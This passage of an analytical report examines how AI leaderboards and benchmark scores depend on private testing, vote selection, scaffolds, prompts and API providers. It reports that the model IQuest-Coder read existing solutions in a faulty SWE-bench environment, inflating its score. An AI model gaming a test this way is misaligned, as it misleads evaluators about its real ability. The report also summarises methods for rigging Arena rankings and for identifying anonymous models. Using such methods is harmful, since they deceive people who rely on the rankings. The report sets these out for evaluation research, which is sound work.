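The researchers also tested the effect on the live site in March 2025 by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena lists the lower score as 1,054 and points out that the two scores' intervals, about 27 and 20 points either way, overlap. With errors of that size, two identical models would differ by at least 15 points nearly 40% of the time. The result is therefore consistent with the accuracy that Arena's intervals indicate, but it shows that ordinary noise can move a model past four others if its developer is free to publish the higher score.

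The second test used two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to be the final model. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. Noise alone would produce such a large gap only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

### Access to users' prompts

Battles also give developers examples of what Arena's users ask, that they can train their models on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models with restrictive licences together received 29.7%, and the 41 models with fully open licences received 8.9%.

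LMArena says the researchers undercounted open models, because their figure of 8.8% for open-source models left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena puts the share of all open models at 40.9%. The researchers' shares for open-weight models (29.7%) and open-source models (8.9%) add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. But open models made up about half of the 243 models, so they still received less data per model than proprietary ones.

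Part of the difference comes from how often Arena picked each model for battles. On their busiest days, an OpenAI model and a Google model each appeared in 34% of sampled battles, while the small developer Reka peaked at 3.3%. These peaks exaggerate the usual gap, because each comes from a single day with 100 to 152 sampled battles. Arena confirms that it showed the best models more often, regardless of developer, to give users a better experience. Testing more private variants also increases a developer's share of the prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

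To estimate how much training on Arena data improves a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with battles from Arena making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a relative increase of 112% from the first to the last. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU did not improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

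LMArena replies that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an LLM judge, so the result doesn't show a gain on Arena. The researchers chose Arena-Hard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general and may not hold for a model trained on Arena's prompts. If human voters reacted as the judge did, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal a gain of about 200 Elo points, but nobody has tested this with human votes.

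The prompts themselves give some reason to expect a smaller benefit. About 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer with recent data has therefore already seen some of the next month's prompts, although Arena's limit on repeated prompts should reduce this advantage.

### Retired models

Arena listed 47 models as retired in April 2025, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of models with fully open licences. The evidence that Arena retired models without announcing it is therefore stronger than the evidence that it treated open models differently.

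Retiring a model can distort the ratings of those that remain. The researchers simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with prompts mostly from one kind of task at first and mostly from another later. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When D was retired halfway through, B's rating included its early wins over D but not the losses that would have followed, so B ranked too high. Models A and C also swapped places compared with their correct ranks. Because the researchers invented the win rates, the simulation shows that retirement can distort ratings but not how much it does so on Arena.

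Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) tested a more drastic change on real votes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They took 57,477 votes on 64 models and deleted every battle involving the most influential model, 6.2% of the total. This changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by 10 places. Arena's retirements should have a weaker effect, because Arena still uses a retired model's old battles to calculate scores, even when the model no longer appears on the leaderboard.

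### The rules now in force

Arena has adopted some of the critics' recommendations. The table compares all five with the current policy.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score, with no withdrawals | No. Arena gives developers the scores of unreleased models privately, and they can withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No. Developers can test several, as far as Arena's system allows |
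| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No. Arena decides, for example when a newer version is available |
| Choose battles that most reduce uncertainty | Partly. Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments, and the rating calculation corrects for uneven match-ups |
| List every retired model | Yes, since June 2025 |

The main new safeguard is a label for scores that may partly reflect luck. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (May 2025) promised to mark a score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would have avoided the label, even though the expected bonus from doing so was 16 points in the example above. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model it tested anonymously before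 release. This tag covers more models, but it stays until there are "enough" fresh votes, and the policy doesn't say how many that is.

The tag warns readers about the luck in a score but doesn't remove it. If the votes from the private test stay in the calculation, a 16-point bonus based on 1,200 votes falls to 8 points after 1,200 new votes and to 4 points after 3,600. Using only votes cast after the release would remove the bonus at once. Arena has made a similar correction at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards. It didn't give a reason in its changelog.

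Other rules address what happened with Llama 4. Arena lists a model before its general release only if the developer publicly promises to release it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the tested version is the one it will release. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. A developer can still tune a model to voters' tastes, as long as it releases that same model.

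The policy has also changed in ways that the critics did not ask for. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allowed the developer of a public model to choose its system prompt, but the current text no longer mentions this option. In the May 2025 policy, Arena promised to release all votes behind the public leaderboard, but it now promises to release only portions of the data. Arena still shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models, so a company that tests more variants still gets more data.

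### How few votes can change first place

Private testing affects which scores reach the leaderboard. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied how much the ranking also depends on individual votes. They used a fast approximation to estimate which votes would change the ranking most if removed, then removed those votes and recalculated the ratings in full to check the result.

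Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changed which model ranked first. GPT-4-1106-preview, in second place, had lost those two votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview once they were removed. MT-bench, a smaller data set with 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more stable. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. MT-bench also had only six models, so its top models' scores were probably further apart.

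The result is less alarming than it sounds. Deleting two such defeats raises the rating of a model with 3,500 battles by only about half an Elo point, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been almost exactly tied, and readers could safely have treated them as equal. The researchers also chose which votes to delete for maximum effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed votes at random, the overall ranking barely changed.

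The same team also ran a stricter test, which counted a change in rank only if the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. In the Arena data, reversing one vote was enough to swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place, but separating their intervals in the new order took 12 reversals. Across all seven data sets, including two from sports, the stricter test required about 13 times as many changes on average. Twelve is still a very small share of the 57,477 votes, so confidence intervals offer little protection against someone who can choose which votes to falsify.

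A real attacker can cast new votes but can't edit old ones. *Vote rigging* works even in battles that don't include the model the attacker wants to promote, because a vote against a rival also helps that model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank, based on a record of 1.7 million votes on 129 models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 strategic votes in a set of about 100,000. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had been in more battles.

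Such an attacker has to know which models are answering. Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models with a precision of over 80% by checking the probability each candidate model assigned to the exact wording of an answer. For models available only through a developer's servers, they compared the answer with a new one from each candidate and were right about 40% to 50% of the time. Neither method requires asking a model its name, so Arena's filter for such questions would not have stopped them.

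They also found an attack that needs no false votes. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen weaker model raised one model from 19th to 4th place, though most models gained between one and seven places. The attack works if the favoured model beats the added one more reliably than its rivals do, because it then wins more of the extra battles than they do.

These experiments used copies of old votes. On the live site, an attacker would also have to get past Arena's bot detection, its daily limit on votes from one IP address and its filter for unusual voting patterns. These defences would not prevent a near tie at the top, and Arena gives every model its own rank even when the scores are almost equal. Readers can recognise a near tie only from the rank spread shown beside each model's rank.

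## What a single number captures, and whether the indices agree

Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena each place every model on a single scale. This works well only if a model that beats another on one kind of task usually beats it on the others too. Benchmark scores mostly rise together, but this is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything.

### How closely benchmarks agree

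Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, partly because they are among its inputs. The lowest of these correlations was 0.46, so a high ECI is fairly weak evidence of how well a model did on that benchmark.

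The correlations depend heavily on which models the comparison includes. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Suppose two benchmarks measure unrelated skills, but developers improve both skills over time, so that release date accounts for 73% of the variance in each score. The scores then have a correlation of 0.73, although neither skill helps with the other. If the comparison covered only half as long a period, the variance due to release date would fall to a quarter of its size, and the correlation would be

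(0.73/4)/(0.73/4 + 0.27) = 0.40

Someone choosing between models from the same few months should therefore expect benchmarks to disagree more often than the median of 0.73 suggests.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the ECI. The analysis kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used each model's best result across its reasoning settings. It filled in missing scores from the five most similar models.

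The largest component captured about half of the variance. The benchmarks that contribute most to this component all have positive weights, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so a model gets a high value by doing well across these benchmarks. Epoch AI interprets the component as general capability.

Equally capable models can still score very differently on a benchmark, because general capability explains only half of the variance in scores. If scores on a typical benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the part that general capability doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 20 × √0.5, or about 14 points. Some of that spread is noise, but filling in missing scores probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are, because the method assumes that models with similar known scores also have similar missing ones.

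To see which other components were real, Epoch AI compared them with components from random data of the same size. Only one stood out, with borderline significance. It has positive weights for benchmarks of agentic work, such as TheAgentCompany (0.42), which simulates office jobs, and OSWorld (0.35). It has negative weights for VideoMME (−0.35), a test of video understanding, the visual physics test VPCT (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were both among the five lowest, although GPT-5 is far more capable, so Claudiness reflects a model's relative strengths rather than its overall capability.

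That profile may not fit newer Claude models. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 leads on CritPt's physics problems and on HLE-Diamond.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the dominance of general capability. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters to a user whose task no developer has trained for, because a high index score is good evidence of how a model will do on such a task only in a deep world.

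Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in the money developers spend on specialised training data, although training on such data could also generalise well to other tasks. A better test would be a benchmark unlike anything in the training data and for which no developer has prepared. Outsiders can't easily design one, because they don't know what the training data contains.

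Researchers also disagree about how many separate abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog*, on AI evaluation methods, contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only a general factor. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to a lack of diversity in the tests used. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that scores on 14 benchmarks were strongly and positively correlated across 39 models. Those models span 2019 to 2025, so shared progress over time probably explains part of the correlation.

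### People and models find different tasks hard

A single ability scale fails when the comparison includes both people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA, while many models have done the opposite. Suppose a person scores above 50% on the puzzles and below 50% on GPQA. On a single scale, the person's ability must lie above the puzzles' difficulty and below GPQA's, so GPQA must be harder. If a model has the opposite results, the puzzles must be harder, and no choice of difficulties and slopes can satisfy both conditions.

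In 2026, researchers extended the Epoch index to four abilities and added human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts. In outline, the expected score is

g + (1 − g) × σ(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + k₃θ₃ + k₄θ₄ − d)

where g is the score from guessing, each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, each k measures how much the benchmark draws on that ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. Because the terms add up, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most. The comparisons with people below describe the end of August 2026, just before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

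| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous chemistry and biology | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with a skilled generalist |
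| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, since no frontier model took the tests that define it |

The models' lead over experts in science partly reflects how these tests work. The best model scored 81% on the chemistry test and experts in the field scored 43%, but the test rewards recall across the whole discipline, which few chemists need for their research.

The four abilities also depend on assumptions that the researchers added. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six per test-taker, and repeated runs of the fit at first produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assumed that each new release in a model family was probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently, with the best models still below the average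 person on puzzles but close to passing every human group on agentic work.

The four-ability fit predicted left-out scores far better than a one-ability fit. However, that comparison included people and the puzzle benchmarks, where a single scale was bound to do badly. It therefore shows that describing people and models together requires more than one scale, but it does not show how many scales are needed to compare models with one another.

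### Predicting scores on unseen tasks

However many abilities models have, an estimate of ability is useful if it predicts results that weren't used to produce it. Psychologists call this predictive validity. To measure it, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues gave 65 models the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). They call this data set WILD.

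The researchers fitted a statistical model to the answers of 55 AI models. It gives each AI model one general ability, which affects every question, and several others that affect only some questions. For each of the other ten AI models, the method received answers to a few questions from some of the tasks. After each answer, it picked the next question as the one expected to most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions. It then predicted the AI model's scores on 112 tasks for which it had none of that model's answers. The researchers repeated this with 20 random splits of the AI models.

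After 16 questions, the predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. Increasing the number to 128 helped only slightly, leaving an error between 5 and 6 points or a little lower. Fitting several abilities worked better than fitting one. Krumdick and colleagues also reduced the cost by choosing questions based on how much information they gave per token. Questions differ greatly in length, so with GPT-4o, an average question from a task about faulty tables costs 60 times as much as one from MMLU's section on world religions. Choosing questions this way cut the tokens needed to reach the same 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000.

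A few questions can therefore show roughly how good a model is, even on tasks it hasn't attempted, but they can't rank the leading models, which are often less than 7 points apart. The main analysis left out reasoning models, although a preliminary check suggested the results apply to them too. The tasks were mainly multiple-choice, mathematics and coding problems, whereas most of the Intelligence Index's weight now comes from work with tools over many turns.

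For longer tasks, the best evidence is that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a combined capability score predicted METR's time horizon better than single benchmarks typically did. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, a model with an 8-point lead could complete tasks about three times as long (2^(8/5) = 3.0). The rate may have changed since, and the horizon is based mostly on software tasks, so it is only indirect evidence of how useful a model would be to a lawyer or an accountant.

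### One total, different profiles

Two models with similar totals can suit different users. In Raschka's snapshot, Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0 combines 40.6 for Knowledge Work and 31.7 for General with 18.9 for Coding and 13.0 for Science. A hypothetical rival that scored 28 in every category would have a similar total, but it would be stronger in Coding and Science and weaker in Knowledge Work and General.

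| Weights: Knowledge Work / Coding / Science / General | Mistral Large 4 | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 (official) | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| 40 / 10 / 10 / 40 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| 10 / 40 / 40 / 10 | 20.0 | 28.0 |

The rival leads by 2 points on the official index. Mistral would score 4 points higher for an office that mostly needs documents and general knowledge, while the rival would score 8 points higher for an engineering team. The two models tie when Knowledge Work and General together make up about 60% of the total weight, assuming those two categories are weighted equally and so are Coding and Science.

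Changing the tests can have the same effect as changing the weights, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 61. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, and the company placed it level with Sol, in a passage that Willison quotes. After revising the index on 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra was 4 points ahead of Sol. In another revision, the company then upgraded Terminal-Bench and added AutomationBench-AA. By 9 September, Astra led Sol by 6 points and was tied with Fable 5.1 at 53.

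Artificial Analysis (2026) gives component scores that help explain the last step. On the new version of Terminal-Bench, Astra scored 59%, Fable 5.1 scored 52% and Sol scored 40%. But Astra was about 45 Elo points behind Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of work products from 44 occupations. An index that gave that test more weight would have shown a smaller improvement. GDPval-AA was removed from the index in October.

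That month's larger revision, v5.0, came with a bigger shift, as the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). One possible reason is that developers of open-weight models had prepared more for the older, public tests. But harder tests can also separate models that scored close together on easier ones.

Industry rankings show that the choice and weighting of tests affect the order of closely matched models more than the position of a model with a large lead. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in July that Claude Fable 5 led all six of Artificial Analysis's industry indices. Below the top models, the order varied by industry. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came fifth in engineering with 53 points, 2 behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It was the best open-weight model in five industries, but DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked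 above it in strategy and operations.

### The same models on different rankings

The table compares seven recent models on the Intelligence Index and the ECI. The November scores come from Artificial Analysis's report on GPT-6.2 and its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. All Intelligence Index scores are for the highest effort setting, while the ECI uses each model's best result on each benchmark. Scores from v4.3 and v5 are not comparable. A dash means the table has no score for that model.

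| Model | Intelligence Index v4.3, September 2026 | Intelligence Index v5, November 2026 | ECI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 65 | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 62 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 60 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 59 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | – | 164 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | – | 162 |

The two indices rank the four models they share in the same order, except that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tie on the Intelligence Index and are 2 points apart on the ECI. Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6 Astra on both, by 8 points each time, but the equal numbers are a coincidence because the units differ. GPT-5.6 Sol is last on both. Four models are too few for a meaningful correlation, and the large gaps among them make agreement easier.

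Arena's ranking differs more. The closest comparison involves an earlier generation of models. In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Claude Fable 5 first with 60, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 56 and GPT-5.5 with 55, while DeepSeek V4 Pro had 44. In Arena's text ranking on 7 July, according to The Decoder, Fable 5 was also first, with Google 7th, OpenAI 10th and DeepSeek 38th. One company can have several models on the list, so fewer than nine companies may have been ahead of OpenAI. DeepSeek was well behind the leader in both rankings, but OpenAI was in the top three on the index and behind Google in the votes.

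Other evaluators can differ from the Intelligence Index even on which model ranks first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect the most capable AI to matter most, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although Fable 5.2 leads it by 3 points on the Intelligence Index. Both tests are noisy and they cover different fields, so this disagreement doesn't show that either ranking is wrong.

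Kan and colleagues also judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, shows a similar weakness on Epoch AI's software index, where it trails Fable 5.1. But the older Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 62 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. That index ran each model in its own developer's coding tool, Codex for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code for Fable 5.1, so the scores reflect both the model and the tool.

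Evaluators also disagree about what counts as the model's own work. Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests on safety grounds, and an evaluator can either send these to Claude Opus 4.8 or count them as failures. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis sent Opus about 8% of the tasks in its index, most of them science questions, and included the answers in Fable's score. If Opus solved half of those tasks, counting them all as failures would have lowered the score by about 4 points, as much as Fable's lead at the time. Sending refused requests to Opus better reflects what a customer receives, but the score then measures two models together.

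In mid-November, three of the top four entries in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* were Claude Fable 5.2 at different effort levels. Effort can matter more than the choice of model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's scores from 43 at low effort to 57 at maximum.

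## How agent software, prompts and API providers change a score

Rankings often show a model's reasoning effort beside its name, but rarely the prompt, scaffold or API provider. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, an essay from late 2025, Epoch AI tested how much each of these can change a score and found that the prompt had the smallest effect.

### Four prompts for the same questions

Evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond through a software library that covers many benchmarks. The questions and answer options are fixed, but each library adds its own instructions.

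| Library | Instructions to the model | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step; give the answer on the last line in a fixed format | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the letter of the final answer | None | 1 |
| Groq's openbench | Give the answer on the last line in a fixed format | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

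Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance can explain a range that wide on a test of only 198 questions, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. The experiment therefore showed no clear effect, but it was too small to detect a real difference of 2 or 3 points.

Developers' own scores show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models, one per developer, with its own results. The published scores ranged from 2.7 points lower to 2.8 points higher, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On average, the published scores were 0.7 points higher. The 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described earlier, is therefore unusual. It may be related to the model's age, since prompts had a larger effect on models that didn't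 reason before answering.

### Three scaffolds for the same model

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent tries to fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check its code. Changing only the agent software, or scaffold, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart of these results, where the two models' scores with three scaffolds range from about 55% to 72%. With 500 problems, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain gaps of 11 or 15.

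A scaffold can influence a score more than a prompt template can, because it includes a prompt template and also determines the agent's tools. One scaffold may offer a special tool for editing files, while another offers only a command line. Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, perhaps because capable models can more easily work around a missing or awkward tool.

The agent's working environment usually has less effect, unless it is faulty. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set. A worse fault inflated the SWE-bench score of IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones. According to The Decoder, the test environment contained the projects' later history, and the model read the existing solutions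 there.

### Two interfaces to one model

An evaluator's software connects to a model through an interface, or API. Most providers support OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so an evaluator can write the code once and test almost any model. But a developer's own interface may have features that the common format lacks. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API.

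The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a much larger gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and Chat Completions on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user. Epoch AI cites this figure but did not check it.

Epoch AI uses Chat Completions for OpenAI models, according to the documentation for its benchmarking hub. Its scores for those models may therefore be slightly too low on tasks with many turns. The choice of API should matter less on GPQA, where the model answers in a single reply.

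### What can go wrong at an API provider

To compare providers, Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond four times with each one, using open-weight models from the gpt-oss, GLM, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 families and keeping everything else the same. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, donated the credits for the tests on its platform.

Every model's score depended on the provider. The Decoder reported that GLM-4.6, then a new model, scored around 80% on Together and Fireworks' own API but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud.

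| Fault | What happened | Would a retry help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rate-limit error | The provider rejected requests because too many had arrived | Usually, after a wait |
| Empty or cut-off answer | The answer stopped before the model had reached its token limit | Sometimes |
| Hidden token limit | The provider cut answers off at a lower limit than it advertised | No |
| Lost reasoning effort setting | Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels | No |
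| Timeout | A few answers took longer than 10 minutes | Sometimes |
| Endless repetition | The model repeated part of its answer until it reached the token limit | Sometimes |

Results can depend on how requests reach a provider, as well as on which provider is used. Fireworks did well through its own API, but requests sent to it through OpenRouter hit rate limits and returned cut-off answers.

In its experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. If a model would normally get 80% right and errors occur at random, half of its requests must fail to bring the score down to 40%. An evaluator who checks the logs would notice that many failures. Epoch AI almost always resolves such errors before it publishes a score, so the experiment exaggerates how much providers distort careful evaluations.

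Faults that produce no error message are harder to notice. A hidden token limit mainly affects questions where the model reasons longest, so the score falls by a few points and still looks plausible. An evaluator who tested gpt-oss through the faulty Bedrock route might conclude that more reasoning doesn't help. Artificial Analysis's 30 retries would not correct either fault.

Providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than Qwen3, an established model. New models often have bugs that providers fix over the following weeks, when independent evaluators are hurrying to publish scores. The developer's own API is a natural reference, but evaluators may not want to send it private test questions. They often try other providers until they reproduce a known score. This helps them find faulty providers, but it makes a match with the developer's score weaker evidence that the score was right.

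Arena has treated the same model on a different host as a separate competitor. In September 2025, it listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 on the platform fal.ai separately from the one on ByteDance's official service. In August 2026, it switched the scores of two Cosmos3 image models from fal.ai to the models' native service.

### 70.3% or 100% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying out moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, compares the number of moves with a human baseline, the median among people who completed the level. BestHub's *Humans Achieve 100% While Top AI Models Score Below 0.4% on ARC‑AGI‑3* gives the formula as

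score = min(1, (human moves/model moves)²)

A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore gets only 25%, so forgetting what it has already tried lowers its score sharply. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best of four frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one scaffold and 70.3% with another in November. ARC Prize had explained the difference in September, when it tested the model's predecessor, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scaffold gives all models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The "Provider Adapter" uses features that the developer built for its own models. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

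The dispute over these features began in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

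OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found a larger effect in its own test of GPT-6 Astra, published five weeks later.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Gain in points | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
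| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard scaffold and maximum effort, and at a lower cost. On games that it solved with both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but one possible reason is that losing private reasoning between moves doesn't affect a model that produces none.

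The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing grand claims about Astra on the 99.9% score. The headline goes too far, because retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games and just let the model use what it has already worked out. But the 62.7% score also reflects a real weakness, since Astra could have written better notes and often didn't.

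The choice of scaffold matters even more in comparisons over time. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, without naming the scaffolds. With the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, so about 37 points of the apparent improvement come from the change of scaffold.

*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* records that ARC Prize also changed the benchmark's standard set-up, rewriting the default prompt when Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1.5%. In the new prompt, ARC Prize explicitly invites the model to carry context forward and makes clear that the last move the model mentions is the one that counts.

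### One scaffold for all models, or the best for each

Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold such as mini-swe-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best agents can do. The ARC-AGI-3 results show why the two approaches can give different scores. The standard scores of the November models come from Faisal. Claude Fable 5.2's other score comes from ARC Prize's results list. It is presumably the adapter score, though the list doesn't name the scaffold.

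| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard scaffold and trails it by 2 with the adapter.

The main argument for a common scaffold is that it removes one explanation for a difference between models. If each developer uses its own, one model may lead because its scaffold is better engineered. A developer could also tune its scaffold to raise its score on that benchmark without improving the agent at anything else. ARC Prize also favors a common scaffold because it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions. The common scaffold also still separates the four models in the table. Their scores span 31 points with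 it but less than 3 with the adapter, which leaves the benchmark close to saturated.

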